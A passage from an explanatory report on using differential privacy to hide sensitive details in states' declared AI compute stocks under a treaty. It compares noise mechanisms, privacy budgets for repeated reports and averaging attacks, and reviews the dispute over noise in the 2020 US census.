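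The two parameters are still roughly comparable. By a formula in *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025), any procedure with ε = 1 also has a μ of at most about 1.23, although a procedure with that μ need not have ε = 1. Most of the gap between a standard deviation of 566,000 and one of 25,000 therefore comes from the choice of D, which is 16 times larger in the first case. Webb and colleagues compare the noise needed to hold an attacker to a given success rate. They prefer ε-differential privacy if the office will only ever publish one figure and Gaussian noise if it will publish more, as in a table.

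### Rounding after the noise

Once the office has added noise, it can round the result, replace a negative figure with zero or adjust a table so that it adds up, without weakening the guarantee. *Enhancing Differentially Private Mechanisms via Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives this rule for μ, and it also holds for ε. A reader could do the same arithmetic on the published figure, so the office reveals nothing more by doing it first. For example, the office could publish a noisy total of 1,013,482 as 1,000,000 to spare readers some meaningless digits.

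The rule covers only steps that use the noisy figure and public information. If an official rejected a noisy total because it was too far from the exact total, then drew another, they would be using the exact total a second time. The published figure would then depend on the exact total in a way that the calculation of ε or μ had not allowed for.

Such adjustments can also introduce errors. Suppose the office published a noisy figure for government sites in the North, where the true figure is 25,000, and replaced any negative result with zero. The published figure would average about 213,000 with the Laplace noise that hides a 400,000 site, and 27,000 with Gaussian noise of 25,000.

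### Letting the loss grow with size

Business statistics have a milder form of the invented country's problem, since a few large establishments can account for most of a local total. Seeman and colleagues proposed per-record differential privacy for such data, which allows a larger privacy loss for larger records. The office publishes a "policy function", a formula that gives the maximum loss for a record of any size. Each establishment can use it to look up its own loss, but the office cannot publish that loss because it would reveal the establishment's size.

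Their method, unit splitting, breaks each large record into pieces no bigger than a threshold and adds enough noise to hide one piece. They measure loss by ρ (rho), which for Gaussian noise equals μ² ÷ 2, so a record split into k pieces has k² times the loss of an unsplit one. With a threshold of 25,000, the invented country's largest site would become 16 pieces and have 256 times the loss of the 25,000 site. The noise would be the same as in the table above, where μ was 16 for the largest site and 1 for the 25,000 site. Per-record privacy accurately measures how little that noise protects the largest site, but does not improve the protection.

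The method works well where large records are rare. In a test on simulated data, Seeman and colleagues achieved a median error of 10 per cent while fewer than 1 per cent of records had more than the basic loss. They also tested it on synthetic data modelled on County Business Patterns, a Census Bureau series on jobs and pay. When they capped each establishment at between 100 and 1,000 employees, with matching caps on pay, most totals missed a 5 per cent error target. Unit splitting gave far smaller errors.

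Squaring becomes a serious problem when records differ by several orders of magnitude. Finley and colleagues give the example of a firm with 10,000 employees and a threshold of 10. The firm would be split into 1,000 pieces and have a million times the privacy loss of a shop with five employees. They propose two kinds of "slowly scaling" methods to reduce this gap. The first adds Gaussian noise to the fourth root or logarithm of a total and then converts the result back. In their example, using the fourth root gives a loss of about 0.3 for the shop and 12.5 for the large firm. The second adds noise directly to the total but draws it from a distribution with fatter tails. Large errors are more common under such a distribution, so a large record is less conspicuous.

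Finley and colleagues tested both kinds on simulated data for 323,402 business establishments. The median establishment had two employees and the largest had 19,589. Fat-tailed noise reduced the highest losses without making the errors much worse. With the logarithmic method, at least three-quarters of the totals in every size group were off by more than 10 per cent.

Making ε grow more slowly with record size weakens the protection of small records. Suppose the invented country adds noise with a standard deviation of 25,000 to its total. With Laplace noise, ε for a site's existence is proportional to the site's size, so it is 1.4 for the 25,000 site and 22.6 for the 400,000 site. With one of the fat-tailed distributions, ε grows with the square root of size, and the values would be 3.3 and 13.2. Only the two largest sites would be better protected than under Laplace noise, and the other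 six would be worse protected. The added protection would also be useless, because an ε of 13.2 still allows a report to multiply a reader's odds that a site exists by more than 500,000.

### Uncertainty intervals instead of unequal guarantees

All these per-record schemes give larger contributors weaker guarantees. Webb and colleagues object that officials would find it hard to defend a policy that gives some businesses strictly less protection than others. Finley and colleagues had already argued that large firms have less to lose because they often have to publish similar facts. That may be true of a listed company's payroll, but a state could hardly assume it of its largest data centre.

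Webb and colleagues prefer to give every establishment the same μ and to vary the range of values that it hides. They build on metric differential privacy, in which the designer defines a distance between datasets and the guarantee is strongest for those that are closest together. Their version compares two possible values, x and y, for one establishment. The values are close if

|ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ γ

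where γ (gamma) is a distance that the office chooses and ψ (psi) is a "neighbour function". This function must be continuous, strictly increasing and concave, and ψ(e^x) must be convex. Together these conditions ensure that larger establishments have wider intervals in absolute terms but narrower ones relative to their size. Location, industry and type of owner count as public and must match exactly.

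They recommend the square root for ψ. The uncertainty interval around x then runs from (√x − γ)² to (√x + γ)². In the invented country, γ is 19.8. The square root of 400,000 is 632.5, so the interval around the 400,000 site runs from 612.7² to 652.3², or roughly 375,000 to 425,000. Around the 25,000 site, the interval is roughly 19,000 to 32,000. The table compares the square root with a fixed D, which is the special case ψ(x) = x, and with a logarithm, which hides about the same percentage of every site.

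| Invented country, thousands of H100-equivalents | Fixed D of 25 | Square root | Logarithm (γ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of 15 | 0 to 40 | 10.5 to 20.2 | 13.6 to 16.6 |
| Site of 25 | 0 to 50 | 19.1 to 31.7 | 22.6 to 27.6 |
| Site of 120 | 95 to 145 | 107 to 134 | 109 to 133 |
| Site of 400 | 375 to 425 | 375 to 425 | 362 to 442 |

The logarithm is closest to the traditional approach, since the p-percent rule also protects every contributor to the same percentage. Webb and colleagues think this gives small firms too little protection and large ones too much. An interval of 10 per cent around a shop with three employees runs from 2.7 to 3.3, which reveals the exact number. The same interval around Disneyland Resort covers more than 7,000 jobs, although the resort itself publishes a figure apparently rounded to the nearest thousand. They also argue that the square root matches what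 an attacker could learn elsewhere. Someone who surveyed local residents to estimate an employer's workforce would make an error that grew with the square root of its size.

This argument does not fully apply to data centres. A rival who estimated a site's size from its power supply or floor area would be more likely to be wrong by a percentage of the true figure. A 10 per cent error on the largest site would be 40,000, well outside the square-root interval. A treaty might reasonably use a different function.

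The reply to the fairness objection is also less complete than it first appears. Webb and colleagues note that their basic method is a special case of Finley and colleagues' method, so the same noise can satisfy both definitions. Webb and colleagues do rule out some perverse functions that the other framework allows, such as one that would let a reader be almost certain that a firm had five employees but place a much larger firm only between 310 and 970. But even with the functions they permit, the intervals change what the office promises each contributor and do not make a large site as hard to detect as a small one.

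The square-root intervals hardly hide a site's existence. Webb and colleagues deliberately leave this protection out, because the number of workplaces is public in the QCEW, the data they designed the method for. A reader who wants to know whether a site of 25,000 exists is comparing 25,000 with zero, which is eight steps of γ away. The guarantee for that comparison is weak, at μ = 8, and for the largest site it is weaker still, at μ = 32. The intervals might suit a company that wants to hide the size of a known data centre, but they don't suit a ministry that wants to keep one secret.

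### From intervals to noise

To protect a table, the office can take the square root of each cell, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of γ ÷ μ, and square the result. It then subtracts γ² ÷ μ² to remove the upward bias that squaring creates. Each site affects only one of the invented country's four inner cells, so the office can add noise to all four without increasing μ and add up the noisy cells to get the total. With μ = 1, the standard deviations would be as follows.

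| Invented country, thousands of H100-equivalents | Exact figure | Noise with fixed D of 25 | Noise with square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, commercial | 560 | 25 | 30 |
| North, government | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| South, commercial | 310 | 25 | 22 |
| South, government | 105 | 25 | 13 |
| National total, from the four cells | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |

The square root makes the small cells much more accurate but reveals that the government has a site in the North. It also makes the size of the noise depend on the true figure, so the office cannot publish the exact standard deviation. Readers can estimate it from the noisy figure, and this estimate becomes more reliable as the true figure grows with the square root, but not with the logarithm.

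Webb and colleagues offer a second method, the "probably no clipping" mechanism, which adds little enough noise for the results to be publishable. The office first makes a noisy estimate of every establishment and uses it to set a ceiling that the true value is very unlikely to exceed. It then adds noise in proportion to the interval around the highest ceiling in each group, rather than around the group's total. Under a treaty with a public cap, the office could skip the first step. The interval below a site of 400,000 is about 24,700 wide, so Gaussian noise of that size on the national total would give every site its square-root interval with μ = 1. A fixed D of 25,000 requires almost the same noise, so the square root makes little difference to a single total, although it helps with detailed tables.

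Through an agreement with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Webb and colleagues tested both methods on confidential QCEW employment records for one state, which they may not name. They set γ at 0.5 and divided the privacy loss among figures for single establishments, industries, counties and the whole state in each of three months, for an overall μ of about 2.28. The first method underestimated the state's employment by 6,198 jobs, and the second by 118. For the median county, the shortfalls were 252 and 11. A few counties had much larger errors, which raised the average shortfall to over 4,300 with either method. In the industry tables, only the smallest groups were off by more than 3 per cent. The Bureau currently withholds more than half of the QCEW's figures, so this would be a large improvement, although a μ of 2.28 gives considerably weaker privacy protection than the μ of 1 used for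 the invented country.

They also built synthetic data for New Jersey, with 208,868 establishments, and Rhode Island, with 25,420, and ran each method 34 times. Ordinary Gaussian noise large enough to hide the largest establishment completely made the data "fairly useless". Of their own methods, the second was much better for statewide totals, to which no single establishment contributes much, and the first was better for wages by industry, where one employer often dominates. Every cell of a compute report would resemble those industries. The largest of New Jersey's more than 200,000 synthetic establishments has 7,629 employees, whereas one of the invented country's eight sites holds 40 per cent of the total. The experiments are good evidence for the method in large economies but little evidence of how it would perform with eight contributors.

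### Multiplying instead of adding

An older kind of noise is also designed for businesses of very different sizes. In 1996 Timothy Evans, Laura Zayatz and John Slanta proposed that an office multiply each establishment's figures by a random number near 1 before compiling any tables. To change each figure by about 10 per cent, the office draws multipliers clustered around 0.9 and 1.1, avoiding values very close to 1. Because the noise is in the underlying records, all the tables add up. In a cell with many similar establishments, the increases and decreases largely cancel out.

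The noise would cancel out much less in the invented country. If the multipliers were exactly 0.9 and 1.1, the largest site would appear as 360,000 or 440,000, and the standard deviation of the total would be about 50,000. The North's government site would appear as 22,500 or 27,500. A reader who knew the multipliers and saw 27,500 could conclude that the true figure was either 25,000 or about 30,600. A region with no sites would always show zero, so any other figure would prove that the region had a site.

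Some published results are therefore possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour, which no finite ε allows. Seeman and colleagues note that the method has no formal guarantee and can reveal facts about large contributors with certainty. Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that the method gives small cells too little protection and distorts large totals. A limited range of multipliers would leave the reader with more possibilities than two exact values do, but a reader who knows the limits could still rule some values out.

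### When the total is the secret

A state that wants to hide its national total can treat two datasets as neighbours when their totals differ by no more than D, and it doesn't need to cap individual sites. With D = 200,000 and μ = 1, σ is 200,000. This noise also protects the existence of the invented country's six smaller sites, since μ is only 0.6 even for the 120,000 site. For the largest site μ is 2, and a reader who starts with even odds would correctly guess whether it exists up to 84 per cent of the time.

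A state that wants to hide a fifth of its total needs noise in proportion to that total, so its relative error stays the same however many data centres it builds, whereas in a census the relative error from noise falls as the number of contributors grows.

The treaty also has to fix D without reference to the true total, for the same reason that it has to fix the cap on sites in advance. If σ had to equal 20 per cent of a state's compute, a state that announced a σ of 200,000 would reveal that it had 1,000,000. A fifth of the treaty limit would be safe, because the limit is public, but it would give a state with little compute proportionally more noise than one at the limit.

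Every other figure in the declaration needs protection too, because exact figures for the North and South would add up to the secret total. A change of 200,000 could fall entirely within one cell, so each of the four inner cells would need noise with a σ of 200,000. The sum of those cells would then have a standard deviation of 400,000, twice that of a total declared alone. Even if the state declared only the total, a figure of 1,000,000 would leave the Verifier with a 95 per cent range of about 608,000 to 1,392,000.

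## Repeated reports and the privacy budget

The calculations so far protect a single report, but a treaty would need many. Scher and colleagues' draft calls for an update at least every 90 days, and a country that reported every quarter for ten years would publish 40 totals. Each new report gives readers more information about mostly the same chips, so the office has to plan its noise for the whole series.

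### Averaging attacks

Suppose the invented country's total stays at 1,000,000 H100-equivalents for ten years, and the office adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 25,000 to each of its 40 reports. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel out when a reader averages the reports. The standard deviation of an average of n independent errors is that of one error divided by √n, so for 40 reports it is 25,000 ÷ √40, or about 4,000. A reader who thinks totals of 1,000,000 and 1,025,000 are equally likely would guess correctly 69 per cent of the time from one report and 99.9 per cent from all 40.

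The attack can still work if the total is growing. If the total rose steadily, a reader could fit a straight line through the 40 reports and estimate the latest total with a standard deviation of about 7,800.

An office might try to defeat averaging by adding the same error each time it answers the same question. The Australian Bureau of Statistics does this in TableBuilder, an online tool for making tables from census data, where two requests that cover the same people get the same error. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) shows how to get around this defence with different requests that have the same true answer. Each request gets its own error, so an attacker can average the results to remove the noise, without any outside knowledge.

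If a compute report kept the same error until the total changed, it would also reveal when each change happened. The published figure would stay the same from quarter to quarter, then jump when the state added even one chip.

### How privacy losses add up

Composition rules give the total privacy loss from several releases. Under the simplest rule, two releases with losses of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010, *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*). Forty reports at ε = 0.1 each therefore have a combined loss of at most ε = 4. A reader who started with even odds could be at most 52 per cent sure after one report, but up to 98 per cent sure after all 40.

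A less pessimistic rule allows for the fact that 40 reports are unlikely all to mislead in the same direction. Henzinger and Safavi, in *Securing Dynamic Data*, give this "advanced composition" formula, which for k releases with the same ε becomes

total ε = k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1 ÷ δ))

Here δ (delta) is a small probability that the guarantee fails. The second term grows with the square root of the number of releases, but the reduction in total ε is small in a short series. If δ is one in a million, the 40 reports have a total ε of 3.7 instead of 4. A δ of one in 100 would lower the total to 2.3, but few defence ministries would accept that risk.

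Gaussian noise has a simpler rule, which Dong and colleagues proved for their parameter μ:

total μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²)

Forty reports with μ = 1 have a total μ of √40, or about 6.3. The averaging attack gives the same answer, since a difference of 25,000 is 6.3 times the standard deviation of the average. Webb and colleagues explain that the rule still holds if the office chooses the noise for each report after seeing the earlier reports, as long as the total never exceeds the agreed limit.

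### The price of a ten-year budget

That limit is the privacy budget, the total loss allowed over all releases. Suppose the invented country wants the same protection from 40 reports together as it had from one, with D = 25,000 and μ = 1. Each report can then have a μ of only 1 ÷ √40, or 0.158, so the standard deviation must be

25,000 × √40 ≈ 158,000

in every report. For a true total of 1,000,000, about 95 per cent of reports would fall between 690,000 and 1,310,000. After ten years, a reader who averaged an unchanged total would have an estimate with a standard deviation of 25,000, as accurate as the single report in the earlier example. The Verifier can average too, but it has to wait for the reports, so a long budget delays the detection of a breach.

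Much more noise is needed if the total itself is the secret. With D = 200,000, each report would need a standard deviation of about 1,260,000, more than the country's entire stock. The Laplace mechanism would also be a poor choice. To keep the total ε at 1 with D = 25,000, each report could have an ε of only 0.025, which would mean a standard deviation of about 1,410,000.

The office does not have to divide the budget equally. It could publish one report a year with a standard deviation of 100,000 and the other three with one of about 224,000, and the total μ would still be 1. It could also publish only annual reports, each with a standard deviation of 79,000. But no division of the budget allows a forty-first report. A treaty with no end date would need a rule for what happens when the budget runs out, or the state would have to add more noise from the beginning.

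### Sharing noise between reports

Repeated reports use so much of the privacy budget partly because each has an independent error. A country could instead draw one error and add it to every report. Averaging the reports would then not reduce the error, but a reader could subtract one report from the next and learn the exact change. If the invented country opened a site of 25,000, the difference would reveal the site's size.

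Another simple method, which Henzinger and Safavi describe, adds noise to the changes instead of the totals. The office counts the opening stock as the first quarter's addition and each later net change as another, with net removals as negative additions. It adds noise to each addition once, and each report is the sum of the noisy additions so far. Because each addition receives noise only once, a standard deviation of 25,000 is enough for μ = 1. But the errors accumulate. The first report is as accurate as a single report would be, but by the fortieth the standard deviation has reached 158,000 again.

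The binary-tree method is a compromise between adding noise to every total and adding noise to every addition. Dwork and colleagues devised one version, and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) devised another in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*. The office groups the quarters into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, sums the additions in each complete block, and adds one permanent error to each sum. For each report, it adds up the noisy sums for the fewest blocks that cover all the quarters so far. The twenty-third report, for example, uses the sums for quarters 1 to 16, 17 to 20, 21 to 22, and 23.

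Over 40 quarters, an addition enters at most six partial sums. For example, an addition made in quarter 5 enters the sums for quarter 5 alone and for quarters 5 to 6, 5 to 8, 1 to 8, 1 to 16 and 1 to 32. By the rule for μ, each partial sum needs an error with a standard deviation of 25,000 × √6, or about 61,000. A report combines at most five partial sums, so the standard deviation of its error is at most 61,000 × √5, or about 137,000. This is only slightly better than 158,000, but most reports need fewer than five sums, so they are more accurate.

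The accuracy varies from one report to the next. The thirty-first report needs five partial sums, but the thirty-second needs only one, and its error has a standard deviation of 61,000. In *Constant matters*, Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) give the example of a heart monitor, where the side of such a boundary on which a reading falls might determine whether the monitor sends an emergency signal. A Verifier that applied the same alarm threshold every quarter would have a similar problem. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) describes a variant of the tree that evens out the error.

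The tree also gives a weaker guarantee than independent noise does. Dwork and colleagues distinguish event-level privacy, which hides a single event, from user-level privacy, which hides everything a person did. The calculation for the tree is event-level, because it protects one addition of up to 25,000 in one quarter. A site that grew by 25,000 in each of the first four quarters would have a μ of about 3.6. A site of 25,000 that opened and later closed could have a μ of 1.3, because it causes two changes. Independent errors of 158,000 would keep that second site's μ below 1, because the site would affect only some of the 40 reports.

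### Better ways to share it

The tree belongs to a family called matrix-factorisation mechanisms. To build one, a designer writes the calculation of running totals as a matrix, or table of numbers, and splits it into two matrices. The office multiplies the additions by one matrix, adds noise, and multiplies the result by the other. Different splits produce different patterns of shared noise, so the designer can look for the split that gives the smallest error.

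Fichtenberger and colleagues found an explicit split that works as the data arrive. The office makes a new random draw, z, each quarter, and the error in report t is

zₜ + ½zₜ₋₁ + ⅜zₜ₋₂ + 5⁄16 zₜ₋₃ + …

Each report therefore contains one new draw of noise plus the draws from all earlier reports, with older draws counting for less. Averaging the reports works poorly because successive reports share much of their error. Subtracting one report from the next also works poorly, because the part of the error they don't share remains.

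Henzinger, Kalinin and Upadhyay (2025), in *Normalized Square Root*, calculated the exact cost of this method. For n reports, the largest standard deviation is D ÷ μ multiplied by about

1.066 + ln(n) ÷ π

For 40 reports the multiplier is 2.24, so the invented country would need a standard deviation of about 56,000 in its last report and 37,000 in its first. The difference between two successive reports would have a standard deviation of about 42,000, which is still enough to obscure an addition of 25,000.

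The advantage grows if the country reports more often over the same ten years. The table gives the standard deviation of the least accurate report under each method.

| Invented country, ten years with D = 25,000 and total μ = 1 | 40 quarterly reports | 120 monthly reports | 520 weekly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in each report | 158,000 | 274,000 | 570,000 |
| Binary tree | 137,000 | 162,000 | 237,000 |
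| Matrix factorisation | 56,000 | 65,000 | 76,000 |

Further improvements will probably be small. Henzinger and colleagues lowered the constant in their formula from 1.066 to 0.846 for long series and proved that no factorisation can get it below about 0.701. If those values held for 40 reports, the standard deviation would be about 50,000 with their method and at least 47,000 with any other. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves a broader limit on the largest error anywhere in a series. No method can make that error grow more slowly with the length of the series than the tree does, even if the office knows all the data in advance. Newer methods can therefore improve on the tree only by a constant factor, but for a treaty with 40 reports that factor matters more than the rate of growth.

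A state that insists on ε-differential privacy would need more noise. The tree with Laplace noise and a total ε of 1 would have a standard deviation of up to 474,000 over 40 quarters. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) reduces the tree's squared error by a factor of about 25 for long series, which would make the standard deviation about a fifth as large.

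These methods are already used for another purpose, training neural networks. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) reports that shared noise made possible the first commercially used neural network trained directly on users' data with an announced formal privacy guarantee.

Any office that shares noise between reports must store some of it. An intruder who obtained the stored noise could subtract it from the published figures. Dwork and colleagues designed their version of the tree to withstand one such intrusion by keeping only a noisy count in memory and adding one more noise term to every report. They also proved that protection against more intrusions requires more noise.

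A state might also change its plans because of what it has published. If a noisy total came out above the limit, the government might postpone a delivery of chips, and the next true total would then depend on the last random error. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, by Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman, presents a problem for which protecting data fixed in advance is not the same as protecting data that respond to earlier results. The tree with Gaussian noise avoids this difficulty because each partial sum has its own error and the rule for μ allows later steps to depend on earlier results. A treaty should require any other method to protect data that respond to earlier results as well.

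### A permanent factor for each site

The US Census Bureau uses a different kind of shared noise in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover jobs and pay. *Total Error and Variability Measures for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (McKinney, Green and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which extends the random multipliers of Evans, Zayatz and Slanta. The Bureau draws one multiplier for each employer and uses it in every quarter. It keeps the smallest and largest possible distortions secret. McKinney and colleagues found that the published figures were very accurate for groups of at least ten jobs, even after allowing for other sources of error such as missing data.

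If the invented country's largest site had a factor of 1.08, the office would count it as 432,000 instead of 400,000 in every report, and averaging the reports would not bring a reader closer to the true size. But if the true size leaked once, perhaps through a company's accounts or a defector, the reader could divide 432,000 by 400,000 to get the factor. The reader could then work out the site's exact size in any other quarter, past or future, for which the office published that site's figure separately.

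A leak does less damage with the tree. If the exact total for quarter 32 became known, a reader could work out the error in that report and subtract it from the next eight, which share it. The standard deviation of the error in the fortieth report would fall from 87,000 to 61,000. Later additions would still have their full guarantee, because the calculation of μ already assumes that the reader knows everything else.

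Permanent factors reveal some facts even without a leak. The government's site in the North has a table cell to itself, so if its size doubled, the published figure would double too. If the other seven sites stayed the same, a new site of 25,000 would raise the published national total by between 22,500 and 27,500, assuming distortions of at most 10 per cent. The method hides the level of a stable figure reasonably well but does little to hide changes. The Bureau does not use it to hide where workplaces are, because it treats their locations as public.

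### Resetting the budget

A state could instead start a new budget every year. With μ = 1 for each year's four reports, the invented country would need independent errors with a standard deviation of 50,000, less than a third of what the ten-year budget requires. The country could also keep reporting indefinitely.

A reset would change how the office counts the loss, but it would not affect what a rival who kept the old reports could learn. With all 40 reports, the rival could estimate an unchanged total with a standard deviation of about 7,900. The total μ would be √10, or about 3.2. A reader who initially thought two totals 25,000 apart were equally likely could identify the correct one about 94 per cent of the time.

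Resetting the budget may still be reasonable for secrets that go out of date. A company might care whether competitors discovered an expansion this year, but not whether they could reconstruct it five years later. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) formalizes this idea with a guarantee that lets the permitted privacy loss for each addition to the count grow slowly as the addition ages. This avoids the sudden change at a reset, and the state can know in advance how much protection will remain after any number of reports.

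Neither approach is well suited to a government site that the state wants to hide permanently. The site adds to the total for as long as it operates, so its existence may be as sensitive in the tenth year as in the first. Budget resets would work better for protecting the date or size of a particular expansion.

### Rounded figures leak when they change

Averaging repeated reports does not undo conventional rounding, because an unchanged total always rounds to the same figure. But rounding reveals much more when the total changes. Suppose the parties raised the treaty limit and the invented country then added 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, while rounding its total to the nearest 100,000. A report of 1,000,000 would place the true total between 950,000 and 1,050,000. The first report of 1,100,000 would show that the total had passed 1,050,000 within the last quarter, so a reader who knew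 the growth rate could place it between 1,050,000 and 1,070,000.

That one change narrows the range by four-fifths. The reader can then add or subtract 20,000 a quarter to estimate all the other totals with the same precision, including those in earlier reports. With growth of 30,000 a quarter, the first change would leave a range of 30,000, and the next would cut it to 20,000 if it came three quarters later, or 10,000 if it came four quarters later.

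Ranges have the same weakness. If a country's reported range changed from "below 500,000" to "500,000 to 1,000,000" while its total was growing by 20,000 a quarter, readers could infer that quarter's total to within 20,000. With wider ranges, a country would change range less often, but each change would reveal its total just as precisely.

Random rounding avoids the sharp boundary, but readers can average repeated reports to estimate the true total. If a country with a total of 950,000 randomly rounded it to a multiple of 200,000, it would report 1,000,000 about three times in four and 800,000 otherwise. The average of 40 such reports would have a standard deviation of about 14,000. The office could repeat the same random choice until the total changed, but this would again reveal the date of each change. It is safer to add noise under a fixed budget first and then round the noisy figure,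 since the rounding uses no more of the privacy budget.

### Corrections and other publishers

A budget also has to cover unplanned reports. Suppose officials discover in quarter 12 that they have left a site of 30,000 out of every report so far. If they correct the old totals but keep the original noise, a reader can subtract one version from the other and get exactly 30,000. If they draw new noise with a standard deviation of 158,000, the 12 extra reports raise the total μ for the series from 1 to 1.14. The office could set aside part of the budget for corrections, but its regular reports would then need more noise.

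With the tree or a matrix method, the office could instead enter the missing 30,000 as an addition in quarter 12. The earlier reports would still be wrong, and the treaty would need to give the state a way to explain this without disclosing the size of the correction. Permanent factors would not solve the problem either. Every quarter, the Census Bureau rebuilds the files behind its workforce indicators from all the historical records. If the invented country did this with its own permanent factors, a corrected figure for a single site would reveal the size of the correction to within about 10 per cent.

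Even one quarter's declaration may amount to several releases. Suppose the invented country publishes a national total, a table by region, a table by type of owner and a table with all four inner cells, and adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 25,000 to every figure. A reader can estimate the national total in four ways and take an average weighted by accuracy, which reduces the standard deviation to about 17,000. Each site contributes to one figure in each of the four releases, so a change of 25,000 in its size has a total μ of 2.

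Different agencies can cause the same problem without coordinating. If a commerce ministry and an energy ministry each published a noisy estimate of the same total with μ = 1, the combined μ would be 1.4. Agencies may choose to hide different amounts, and *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) extends the rule for Gaussian noise to such cases. The designer calculates the loss from each release for the same change in the data, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared losses. If the energy ministry added noise of only 5,000 to one estimate of national compute, that release would have μ = 5 for a site of 25,000. Adding the treaty office's entire ten-year budget of μ = 1 by this rule would bring the total to only 5.1, so the treaty office's noise would be almost irrelevant.

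Privacy losses do not accumulate if the agencies cover separate sites. If one office reported only on the North and another only on the South, no site would appear in both reports, so each site would have only the loss from its own region's report. Henzinger and Safavi call this parallel composition and give the example of schools that each publish figures about their own pupils.

Webb and colleagues chose a formal method for US business statistics partly because such methods are known to withstand attacks that combine releases, whereas withholding cells may not. But the office can apply the composition rules only to releases it knows about. A treaty would have to put one body in charge of the privacy budget and require every ministry, regulator and regional government to clear its compute figures with that body before publishing them.

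## The dispute over noise in the 2020 US census

The 2020 US census is probably the largest use of differential privacy in official statistics. The Census Bureau added calibrated noise to most of its published population figures, including those that states use to draw voting districts. Researchers and at least one state government objected before the Bureau published the first official noisy figures, and in June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned the practice. This history gives some evidence about whether people who depend on an official figure will accept random errors in it, which the calculations in the earlier sections cannot show.

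### Why the Bureau gave up swapping

Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would identify a person who answered the census. In the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, it relied heavily on data swapping. Its staff picked households that stood out in their neighbourhoods, paired each with a similar household elsewhere, and exchanged their locations before compiling the tables. In 2010 both households in a pair had the same number of adults and the same number of children, so swapping did not change the population of any block (the smallest census area, often a single city block). The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret.

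Computer scientists had proved in 2003 that readers can rebuild a database from enough accurate statistics about it. The Bureau later tested whether its own 2010 tables were open to this attack. Its staff took 34 published tables, with counts by age, sex, race and ethnicity for blocks and larger areas, and treated every figure as an equation. The unknowns were the numbers of people in each block with each combination of characteristics. Software searched for whole numbers that satisfied the equations. This produced about 309 million records, one for each person counted, with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity but no name.

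John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, presented the first results in 2019. About 46 per cent of the reconstructed records exactly matched a confidential record from the same block, and 71 per cent matched if the age could be wrong by a year. To attach names, the staff looked up each record's location, age and sex in commercial databases. They found names for 138 million records and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population. With a more accurate list of names and addresses, correct identifications rose to 179 million.

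An outsider using the commercial databases would have been wrong more often than right, and could not have checked the matches against the Bureau's confidential records. In a paper on the role of chance in the experiment, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, made the more basic objection that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches guesswork would produce. In their simulation, a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody in the block about 53 per cent of the time. If the guesser also assumed that everyone had the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41 per cent of guesses would match on every characteristic, not far below the Bureau's 46 per cent. Ruggles and Van Riper compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

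The Bureau's fullest reply was *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, by Abowd and colleagues. It focused on people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, because always guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them. In blocks the attack had reconstructed perfectly, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 per cent accuracy. Abowd and colleagues also showed that an attacker could use published data alone to verify that the reconstruction was perfect in 70 per cent of blocks, which held 97 million people. These results answer the objection about chance for those 3.4 million people, but they are only about 1 per cent of the population.

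Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania led a separate study, described in Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures*. Their method ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real, so an attacker can focus on the most reliable ones. An attacker using this method did better than one who knew only the general make-up of the population, so the published tables must have revealed more than that.

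*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) questions whether the Bureau was measuring the right thing. A reader of the new, noisy figures can still guess most people's race correctly by assuming that they belong to the majority in their block. No method can prevent this without making the figures useless, because the table exists to describe the block. Differential privacy limits only what a reader learns because a particular person's record is in the data. If the Bureau's old tables failed a test that its new ones would also fail, that failure is a poor argument for replacing the method. But it is harder to explain the attack's accuracy on people outside the majority in this way.

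### How TopDown adds noise

The replacement was a procedure called TopDown. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) gives an overview of the system around it. TopDown works through six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. At each level it first counts people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age, and adds random noise to each count. The noise follows a version of the bell curve restricted to whole numbers.

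These noisy counts are inconsistent with one another, and many are negative. TopDown therefore starts with the nation and finds the table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the noisy counts. It divides that table among the states so that the state tables add up to the national one, then divides each state's table among its counties, and continues down to the blocks. The result is a set of artificial individual records, from which the Bureau compiles its tables.

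The Bureau kept some figures, which it calls invariants, exact. These include the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of dormitories, prisons and similar facilities in each block. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), besides adding noise, the Bureau published less detail in most tables and withheld some cells in the tables on detailed race and ethnicity.

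The privacy budget grew during the design. The first test data, published in 2019, had a total ε of 6. *Final demonstration census data* records a rise to 12.2 in the test data of April 2021 and to 19.61 in the last test version. The Bureau announced the final settings in June 2021, with an ε of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing units.

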